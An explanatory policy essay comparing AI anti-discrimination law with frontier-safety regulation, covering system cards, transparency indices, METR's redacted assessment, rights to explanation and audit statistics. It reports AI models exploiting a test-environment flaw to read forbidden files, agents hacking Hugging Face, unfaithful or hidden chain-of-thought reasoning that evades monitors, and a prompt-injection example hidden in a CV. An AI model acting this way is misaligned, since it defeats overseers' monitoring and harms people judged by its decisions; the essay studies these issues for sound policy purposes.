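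Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, targeted state AI laws in general. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge them in court, and it put some states' broadband funding at risk. Colorado's 2024 act was the order's main example of a bad law, on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers to avoid differences between groups. The intervention in xAI's case appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law after the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

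Two federal proposals would override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and require outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risk, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The other, a rival draft by Anthropic, leaked in October. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for the evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Anthropic's draft would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws.

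Congress would replace the states' duties for frontier AI with federal ones, which might be weaker or stronger. On discrimination, the administration has attacked a state law and reduced federal enforcement, but it has not proposed a comparable federal duty to look for bias in AI systems.

### Different harms or different politics?

The states had begun to separate the two subjects before Trump returned to office. In 2024, Colorado legislated on discrimination. That same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about mass casualties and other catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York City had already adopted its bias-audit law in 2021, when few legislators were thinking about frontier models.

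States had good practical reasons to separate the two. A frontier law can concentrate on a few wealthy developers, while a discrimination law has to cover thousands of employers, landlords and lenders who make consequential decisions, often with much simpler software. States also already had discrimination statutes and agencies to build on, but nothing comparable for a model that helps to make a weapon.

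These differences don't explain why Colorado dropped risk management as a way to address discrimination. No company ever had to carry out the 2024 act's impact assessments, so the legislature had no evidence that they failed in practice. Colorado still requires insurers to manage the risk that their algorithms discriminate unfairly, and Goodwin notes that the state's privacy law may also require a lender to assess its software.

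Safety legislation also met political opposition. SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, the same standard that Colorado applied to discrimination, and many technology companies opposed both measures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Colorado repealed its law. The laws that followed them rely mainly on disclosure.

But SB 53 still requires frontier developers to publish a plan for managing risk and follow it, a duty that Colorado dropped for lenders. Many frontier developers already had such plans, and Anthropic endorsed the bill, whereas Colorado's duties would have meant new work for many more businesses. The discrimination rules also faced a federal government that rejected the idea of disparate impact. The nature of the harms explains well why the laws are separate, but compliance costs and politics better explain why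 only the frontier laws still require a risk plan.

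## Does publishing information about a model serve both goals?

Laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 rely heavily on requiring developers to publish information. Leading developers also issue system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model before release. A system card could help people judge both a model's fairness and its danger, but how much it helps depends on who reads it and what they need to know.

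### What different readers need

Suppose a recruitment agency builds a CV-screening tool on a developer's language model. Journalists and voters can press both companies to improve if they know the main facts. For fairness, these include where companies use the model and how its errors differ between groups. For safety, they include what the developer concluded about weapons and cyberattack risks, which incidents have occurred, and whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

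A regulator can order changes, so it needs enough evidence to justify them. To judge fairness, it needs the tool's results for each group, the fairness measure the company chose, and any tests the tool failed. To judge danger, it needs the full results of the weapons tests, the known weaknesses of the filters, and information about models the developer uses only internally.

The agency has to decide whether and how to use the model. It would want to know which languages and countries the training data cover, which biases the developer found, and whether an update might change the rankings. Its safety questions are narrower, such as which uses the developer prohibits and which filters must stay on.

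Independent researchers who want to check a developer's claims can do little with a score unless they also have the questions, code and settings behind it. They may learn more about fairness by sending the model thousands of test CVs, if the developer allows it, than by reading any document. To check claims about danger, they need the test procedure and examples of the model's answers, some of which would be unsafe to publish.

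A system card is better suited to judging danger than fairness, because the developer can run its own tests for weapons knowledge, while only the agency and its clients know whom they rejected.

### One system card, line by line

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic has since issued a card for the 5.2 models, and Mowshowitz's commentary on it covers the same main topics in the same order.

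| | Bias against groups of people | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Space in the card | About 3 pages | About 30 pages on weapons and cyberattacks |
| Tests | One public benchmark | Human-run and automated tests in biology and chemistry, and four main hacking tests |
| Main results | Accuracy of 89.9% and 100%, bias scores of −0.91% and 0.03% | Could help make a known weapon but not replace rare experts; strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had released |
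| Outside testers | None mentioned | METR tested the model's ability to do AI research, and others tested the cyber filters |
| Effect on release | None stated | Strict filters for the public, looser ones for vetted organisations |

The bias benchmark, BBQ, consists of short questions about people who differ in a characteristic such as age, race, gender or disability. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet at a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. With no further information, the right answer is "unknown", and the model answered essentially all such questions correctly. Another version adds that the younger person couldn't remember people's names. On questions with such clues, the model was right 89.9% of the time, up from 84.1% for Mythos 5.

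The bias score measures whether the answers lean towards stereotypes (above zero) or away from them (below zero). In the benchmark's original formula for questions with clues, it is

bias score = 2 × (answers that fit a stereotype ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

If Anthropic used this formula, −0.91% means that about 49.5% of the answers naming someone matched a stereotype. Anthropic explains that the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

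These are good results, but the card gives only an overall score. A model that leaned towards stereotypes about age and equally strongly against stereotypes about race could also score close to zero. The questions have also been public since 2021, so the model may have seen them in training.

The card's other bias tests are about opinions rather than the treatment of people. Anthropic gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, and another Claude model judged the responses even-handed for 98.3% of the pairs.

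The sections on danger are more useful because Anthropic connects the results to a decision about release. They also include some unflattering findings. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. In a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Readers can disagree with that judgement because Anthropic published the result.

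### What a hiring firm could learn from it

The recruitment agency would learn that the model seldom states a stereotype when a short question invites one, but much less about how the model ranks people. In BBQ, the model can answer "unknown", but a ranking tool has to put one of two equally qualified applicants first, so a bias that never appears in BBQ could still affect who gets an interview.

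The card has no results for CVs, so the agency could not find out whether the model marks people down for a foreign name or a career break. The agency also could not find out how its own instructions would affect the model's responses, because Anthropic ran BBQ without any. The paragraph on training data lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, but gives no amounts and no breakdown by language or country.

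The security tests may be more useful to the agency than the bias test. An applicant could hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank that applicant first, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic reports that, on an outside benchmark, the model resisted such attacks better than any earlier Anthropic model. This matters for fairness too, because a successful attack would push honest applicants down the list. The agency would also learn that Fable's filters block some harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity, so it might want to check whether they interfere before using the model to screen virologists.

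### How much developers disclose

One system card cannot show what is normal in the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and then settled their differences. Companies could dispute their scores and supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

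In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This is the latest edition listed on the project's page.

The fall does not prove that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the indicators were new, some of the others were stricter, and the list of companies had changed. But there was some real backsliding. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

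Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter, with an average of 15%. IBM earned half of all the points in this area, and eight companies earned none. Companies averaged 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power.

Anthropic and OpenAI both received 60% for disclosing risks and 80% for disclosing safeguards, but 0% for data properties and computing power. Outsiders would therefore have less information for tracing the origins of a bias than for judging safety measures. Even on risks, the average across all companies was only 32%, and only four companies both evaluated risks before release and published the results when they released the model.

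Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters for both goals because a model trained on test material can look fairer or more capable than it is.

A high score means only that a company discloses a lot, so it does not show that IBM's model is fair or safe. The index also gives disclosing water use the same weight as disclosing a risk evaluation.

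### When publishing helps an attacker

Publishing some information about a model's dangers can itself be dangerous. If a developer published the exact wording of a request that got past its biology filter, people could copy it. A detailed account of how the model helped an expert solve a difficult step in making a weapon might help someone else solve it too. A developer can publish the overall result and withhold these details, but outsiders then cannot check whether the result is right.

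Publishing evidence of bias rarely creates a security risk. Telling the public that a tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified older applicants and 10% of qualified younger ones does not help anyone make a weapon. An employer might worry about lawsuits, and the underlying records need privacy protection, but neither is a security reason to keep the percentages secret.

Training data are a harder case. A list of the languages and countries they cover would help people look for bias at almost no risk. But if a developer removes dangerous biology papers from the data, publishing a list of those papers would help an attacker find them.

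Filters can also be unfair. Suppose a biology filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless questions in English and 8% in Portuguese. Brazilian researchers would get worse service, and publishing those two figures would do little to help an attacker. But if the filter also misses dangerous requests more often in one language than in another, publishing that would show an attacker which language to use. A developer could publish the rate of wrongly blocked questions for each language and give the rate of missed attacks only to a regulator or trusted evaluator.

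Companies may also overstate the conflict with security. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. These include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

Wan and colleagues suggest other motives for secrecy. Companies face copyright lawsuits over their training data and may see computing power as a competitive advantage. Publishing a model's risks could also expose them to claims from people the model harms. These motives are a better explanation than fear of attackers for why companies say so little about their data.

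### What Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

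METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers speed up.

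Withholding information that could help rivals move faster is different from keeping instructions away from attackers. It could avoid worsening a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. They also cannot test METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledges had several plausible interpretations.

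The arrangement still gave the public more than Anthropic's own claims. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR had also read the private version of the *Risk Report* (2026) on catastrophic risks, which Anthropic published in redacted form in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk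 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. A company could report bias the same way. If it allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points between age groups and measured 9.7, it could truthfully announce that its tool had passed. Someone who could compare the announcement with the private figures would notice what it left out.

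### Sharing information without publishing it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a system of layered disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It has therefore begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and the evaluators publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

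This is an improvement on a company's summary of its own tests, but it works only if the outer layer contains enough detail for readers to challenge the conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Readers know roughly what a financial auditor's approval means, even when the audit is private, because auditors apply agreed accounting rules. Evaluators of loss of control have no equivalent, and Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while the public has to rely on opaque judgement.

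For bias, the statistical methods are better established, so a confidential audit could be more reliable. But the people affected should still know which measure of fairness the company chose. An audit summary could give the measure, the limit and the gap for each group without revealing anyone's personal data.

Confidential filing gives a regulator the details a company can't safely publish. California already uses it for developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, which SB 53 exempts from state public records requests. The exemption makes sense for a summary that describes how a model might escape control. But it also means the public has to trust officials to understand the evidence, and Scott Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. These summaries do little for fairness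 because they cover only catastrophic risk.

Vetted researchers can look for problems that neither the company nor a regulator thought to check for. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent. National authorities approve researchers, who can then ask very large platforms for data to study systemic risks, including discrimination. A platform can ask an authority to change a request that would endanger its security or confidential information, but the authority decides.

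AI developers mostly decide for themselves who gets access. Five companies in the index disclosed that they give outside researchers free use of their models, but only Amazon and IBM published figures on who receives special access. The evaluators named in Anthropic's announcement include METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in frontier models' capabilities. A statistician who studies discrimination in hiring might not qualify, even though she would need less sensitive information than those evaluators do.

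Researcher access is probably the most useful of these remedies for fairness, because many researchers can look for bias in different languages, jobs and groups. For safety risks, confidential access for a few specialists is better, because each additional person who sees a working attack could leak it.

### Do security redactions hide unfair treatment?

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

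Security redactions could hide unfair treatment when a safety measure is itself unfair, as with the biology filter. The trade-secret exception is a bigger concern, because a company could use it to withhold the make-up of its training data, which outsiders need to trace the source of a bias. In METR's assessment, the missing evidence was about the speed of AI research, so it is not an example of either problem.

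A developer can leave information out of a report without having to redact it. METR (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, yet the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. Most evidence of bias is missing from frontier reports for a similar reason, since the laws behind them require reporting only on catastrophic risks and a developer never has to justify leaving that evidence out.

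To reveal unfair treatment, a legislature would therefore have to require developers to publish specific facts, such as bias results for each characteristic and the languages in the training data, rather than only tighten redaction rules. It could then allow a security redaction only if the developer explained to a regulator how an attacker might use the information. Developers could often give such an explanation for the details of a weapons evaluation, but seldom for an error rate.

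## Can one kind of explanation serve the affected person and the safety evaluator?

Even the most detailed system card would not explain why the lender rejected Elena, the loan applicant in Denver. She needs true reasons that she can understand and use to challenge the decision. If the lender counted someone else's unpaid phone bill against her, a letter citing only "insufficient creditworthiness" would not help her find and dispute the error.

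A safety evaluator studying the same model cares less about one past decision than about what the model will do in situations nobody has tested, such as whether an agent built on it would switch off its own monitoring to finish a task. Evaluators can use technical material that most applicants would not understand, but an explanation helps them only if it predicts the model's behaviour.

### The legal right to reasons

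Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can usually demand human review of a significant decision that software made alone, and can contest the result. To make this possible, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on what that phrase means is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The agency added nothing, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce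 the ruling, decided the agency had done enough, so CK went back to court.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, the value it gave to each fact about her, and a year of other people's scores to check it against. The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

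Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were a trade secret, and Austrian law normally denied access in such cases. The judges held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance for every case. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This is a sensible compromise, because a court's expert could test a formula that CK probably could not have tested herself.

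Article 15 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, the same court extended that coverage in 2023 by ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. But the rule may still not cover a recruiter who weighs a software ranking against other evidence.

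Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system for hiring, credit or most other listed uses, even if a person makes the final choice. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already grant this right.

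It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke postpones the high-risk requirements for hiring and credit to December 2027, but does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that provisions the amendments do not address keep their dates, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. On paper, then, the right already exists. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so an employer could argue that no system qualifies yet. An employer with an old, unchanged tool might also claim the exemption for systems already on the market.

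Besides the description that Colorado's new act will require, Elena has a right under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act to her lender's reasons for refusing her credit. The lender's "adverse-action notice" must either state them or tell her that she can request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that the reasons must be specific, give the main grounds for the refusal, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In May 2025 the agency withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), but the law firm Krieg DeVault advises that a lender still cannot excuse itself by saying its technology is too opaque to understand.

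All these rights concern decisions already made. None requires a company to say how its model would behave on a different task, which an evaluator needs to know.

### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose Elena's lender approves scores of 600 or more. A typical applicant scores 630 and Elena scores 592, for these reasons:

| Factor | Elena compared with a typical applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
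| Income | $44,000 instead of $52,000 | −16 |
| Existing debts | Higher | −11 |
| Unpaid phone bill | One instead of none | −25 |
| Neighbourhood | More past defaults | −6 |
| Time in current job | Longer | +20 |
| Total | | −38 |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. In this model every $1,000 of income adds two points, so the lender could tell Elena, "With $4,000 more in income you would have been approved." She can understand this, it doesn't reveal the formula, and the lender can check it by running the model again.

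But it is only one of several true counterfactuals. Without the phone bill, which isn't hers, Elena would have scored 617. A lender that mentioned only her income would be telling the truth but omitting the one mistake she could correct. A better rule would require the lender to name every factor that would have reversed the decision if it alone had matched the typical applicant's. Elena's lender would then also have to name her debts and the phone bill.

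Feature attribution divides the result among the inputs, as the table does. The division is exact here because the model only adds up points, but many models combine inputs in other ways. Suppose a low income alone lowers the score by 10 points and an unpaid bill alone lowers it by 10, but together they lower it by 50. If an analyst adds the low income first, income accounts for 10 points and the bill for 40. If the analyst adds the bill first, the shares are reversed. A common method, Shapley values, averages each input's share over all possible orders and assigns 25 points to each.

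Elena could easily misread the 25-point attribution, because removing the bill would gain her 40 points. An attribution is therefore a poor guide to what she should do next. It is more useful to an auditor who wants to know which inputs matter most across thousands of loans. The Austrian court in CK's case had asked whether CK was entitled to know how much each variable influenced her score. The CJEU did not require that, and a counterfactual is probably better for most applicants.

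The third method is to examine the calculations inside the model. A points system has no hidden steps, but a neural network that reads Elena's whole application performs many intermediate calculations. Engineers can record the results, called activations, for many applications from Latino and non-Latino customers and look for a pattern that separates the groups. They can then neutralise that pattern and run Elena's application again. If her score rises from 592 to 601, the network was probably inferring her ethnicity from her name, neighbourhood or wording, and lowering her score because of it. The attribution table would show at most a small penalty for her neighbourhood.

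This would give Elena strong evidence of discrimination, though she would need a court or regulator to order the test. The method can also help an evaluator predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed, because an internal pattern may carry over from one task to another. A counterfactual about $4,000 would not help the evaluator predict how the same network would behave as an agent with access to a company's email.

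### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like it could serve both readers, since a loan applicant could read why the model refused them and an evaluator could read whether it was planning something harmful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls reading the chain of thought one of the most valuable tools for monitoring advanced AI. It cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

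The text is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which it may not:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Testers can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need to write something in order to have room to calculate, although the words do not describe the calculation. Testers can alter the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
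- The model may hide information in its choice or order of words. Testers can paraphrase the reasoning, and if the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying something a reader could not see.

Unreliable reasoning harms the two readers differently. An evaluator reading thousands of records can still learn a lot if most of them are incomplete, because even one written plan to avoid monitoring is worth investigating. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers should test separately whether reasoning is accurate and whether a monitor can use it. Elena has only one decision to examine. If the explanation she receives omits the reason that determined the decision, she may waste her appeal on the wrong point.

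The affected person may not see the model's reasoning, because companies often show customers only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how a model's thinking and its answer can diverge.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could give plausible explanations that omitted what had influenced their answers. Newer experiments found the same problem in decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on job applications, loans and university admissions. Another language model suggested characteristics that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one of them. The researchers measured how often the decision changed and checked whether the model's reasoning cited that characteristic as a justification. They called a bias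 "unverbalized" if the characteristic shifted decisions significantly but was cited as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, but in the approval it said that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

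Arcuschin and colleagues also found influences that an ordinary bias audit might not look for. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish although the job did not require it. Some of these factors may be legitimate, so the method identifies influences to investigate but does not prove discrimination. It also relies on a language model to judge what counts as a justification, and that model agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time.

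The models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models still have the problem. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent system cards still report some unfaithful reasoning, although less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that in some situations the model reasons less faithfully than an earlier one.

### A safety tool applied to hiring

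Arcuschin and colleagues took their CVs from an earlier experiment, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which also tried to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. They gave each of 111 real CVs different names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in interview rates had to come from those signals.

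Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, two of which explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups. The instructions worked in a simple version of the task, where the four open models, whose weights anyone can download, showed differences of no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants.

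With these additions, differences in interview rates reached 12 points. The gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small 24B. It reached 6 to 9 points for commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they answered only "yes" or "no". Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The bias remained after the researchers deleted the diversity statements on Meta's page, so those statements did not explain it.

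Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the racial bias, but the bias returned when the prompt required them to be highly selective. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and later introduce it by adding a sentence about how competitive the job is.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and wrote that her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, and listed his lack of experience at a modern technology company among its reasons.

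A model's written reasoning may be especially unreliable when it screens CVs. It can judge a CV without working through any steps, so it can easily write a respectable justification afterwards. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the reasoning may be more accurate on demanding tasks, where the model needs it to reach an answer. Planning a long cyberattack is such a task, so safety evaluators have better grounds for relying on written reasoning than rejected applicants do.

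Since instructions had failed, the researchers changed the open models' internal calculations. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find the average activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model distinguishes, say, Black from white applicants. For each activation v, they replaced its position along that direction with the midpoint between the groups, b:

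v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The vector u has length one, so v · u measures how far v extends along u. If v · u averages 3 for one group and −1 for the other, the midpoint is 1, and the formula sets v · u to 1 for every applicant. The researchers made this change for race and gender at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

The remaining bias was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had derived it from examples that stated race or signalled it in other ways. Evaluators hope for this kind of generalisation. The technique came from research into how models refuse requests, a central concern of safety work.

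The edit is also legally attractive because it applies the same change to everyone, and nobody needs to know an applicant's race to use it. The landlord in the earlier example, by contrast, could equalise his error rates only by using different cut-offs for different groups. The edit makes a model treat otherwise identical CVs alike, but it would not equalise error rates between groups whose CVs differ.

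Editing the activations lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 1 percentage point or less in three of the models, but by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic hiring task, Gemma-3 12B also went from accepting 53.5% of applicants to 67%, a change an employer would notice. The experiment covered only two races and two genders and left out detailed job descriptions. It did not test age, so it cannot show whether the method would help someone like Mobley. An employer that rents a closed model cannot edit its activations and would depend on the developer to do it.

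The edit also would not give a rejected applicant any reasons. It prevents some unfair decisions, but the rest still need an explanation. Karvonen and Marks also tried to use internal patterns to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings, which is close to an evaluator's usual task. They found a suggestive correlation but tested few models, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which instructions would fail.

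### Training a model to sound reasonable

If a lender sent rejected customers a model's written reasoning as their explanation, the model's developer would have a motive to train it to write reasons that sounded polite, confident and lawful. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions without changing what it does. Evaluators would then lose one way of detecting those intentions.

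Applicants could lose evidence as well. In experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, responses from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more openly than those from the other models. On one question about race, 67.5% of its responses did so, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Its responses on loan decisions sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant. Customers might find such remarks offensive, and a developer could easily train a model to stop making them. Auditors would then lose a clue, while any effect of race on the decisions might remain.

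Recent models may make the conflict worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Davies and Bearman add that the model was much better than its predecessors at controlling the content of its written reasoning. A model would probably need that ability to deceive anyone, though having it does not prove that the model does so. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the public criticism that followed suggests that disclosure alone may not persuade a developer to keep reasoning easy to monitor.

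Affected people and safety evaluators both benefit from reasoning in ordinary language. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a readability score from 0 to 4, which would measure only whether a person can follow the text. Rewarding a model for agreeable content, by contrast, could train it to leave things out.

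The safest arrangement is to produce two texts. The developer would keep the model's raw reasoning for monitoring, without rewarding or penalising its content. The lender would write a separate explanation for the applicant and test it by changing her data and running the model again. The lender should not rely on asking the model what would have changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues note that earlier research found language models unreliable at describing the smallest such change.

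Developers have good reason not to publish raw reasoning, because it can contain dangerous information and competitors could use it to train their own models. Davies and Bearman would give access to qualified outsiders such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Courts could extend similar access to disputes over individual decisions by following the CJEU's approach to trade secrets. A court's expert could read the raw reasoning, rerun the application with the disputed facts changed, and tell the applicant which facts affected the result.

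## Can the same tests and audits find both bias and dangerous capabilities?

A court's expert can find out why a lender refused Elena, but cannot tell from her file alone whether the lender treats Latino applicants worse in general, or whether the model behind the decision could help someone make a weapon. Both questions require systematic tests, and lawmakers have started to require outside audits, in New York City for hiring tools and in Illinois for frontier AI developers.

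### Averages and worst cases

A bias audit usually compares averages. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

impact ratio = 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb for hiring, a ratio between two groups' selection rates below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. With 100 people in each group, a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap this wide more than one time in ten.

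A large company can have the opposite problem. If its tool selects 30% of men and 28% of women, the ratio is 0.93, well above the guideline. But if a million women apply over the years, 20,000 of them miss a shortlist that they would have made at the men's rate. To detect such a small gap, an auditor needs a lot of data. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

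n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For 30% against 28%, the answer is about 8,000 people per group. For 30% against 20%, it is only about 290.

Small minorities are harder to study. Even with a very large comparison group, the auditor needs about 4,000 members of the minority to detect the two-point gap. If the minority makes up 2% of applicants, that requires about 200,000 applicants.

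Safety evaluators often look for rare events. Suppose they send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and its filters block them all. If the filters fail with probability p, the chance of 3,000 blocks in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a 0.1% failure rate, a model that received ten million dangerous requests would answer about 10,000 of them, and an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

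This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks. But 3,000 rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial, and a skilled attacker searches for weak points instead of picking requests at random.

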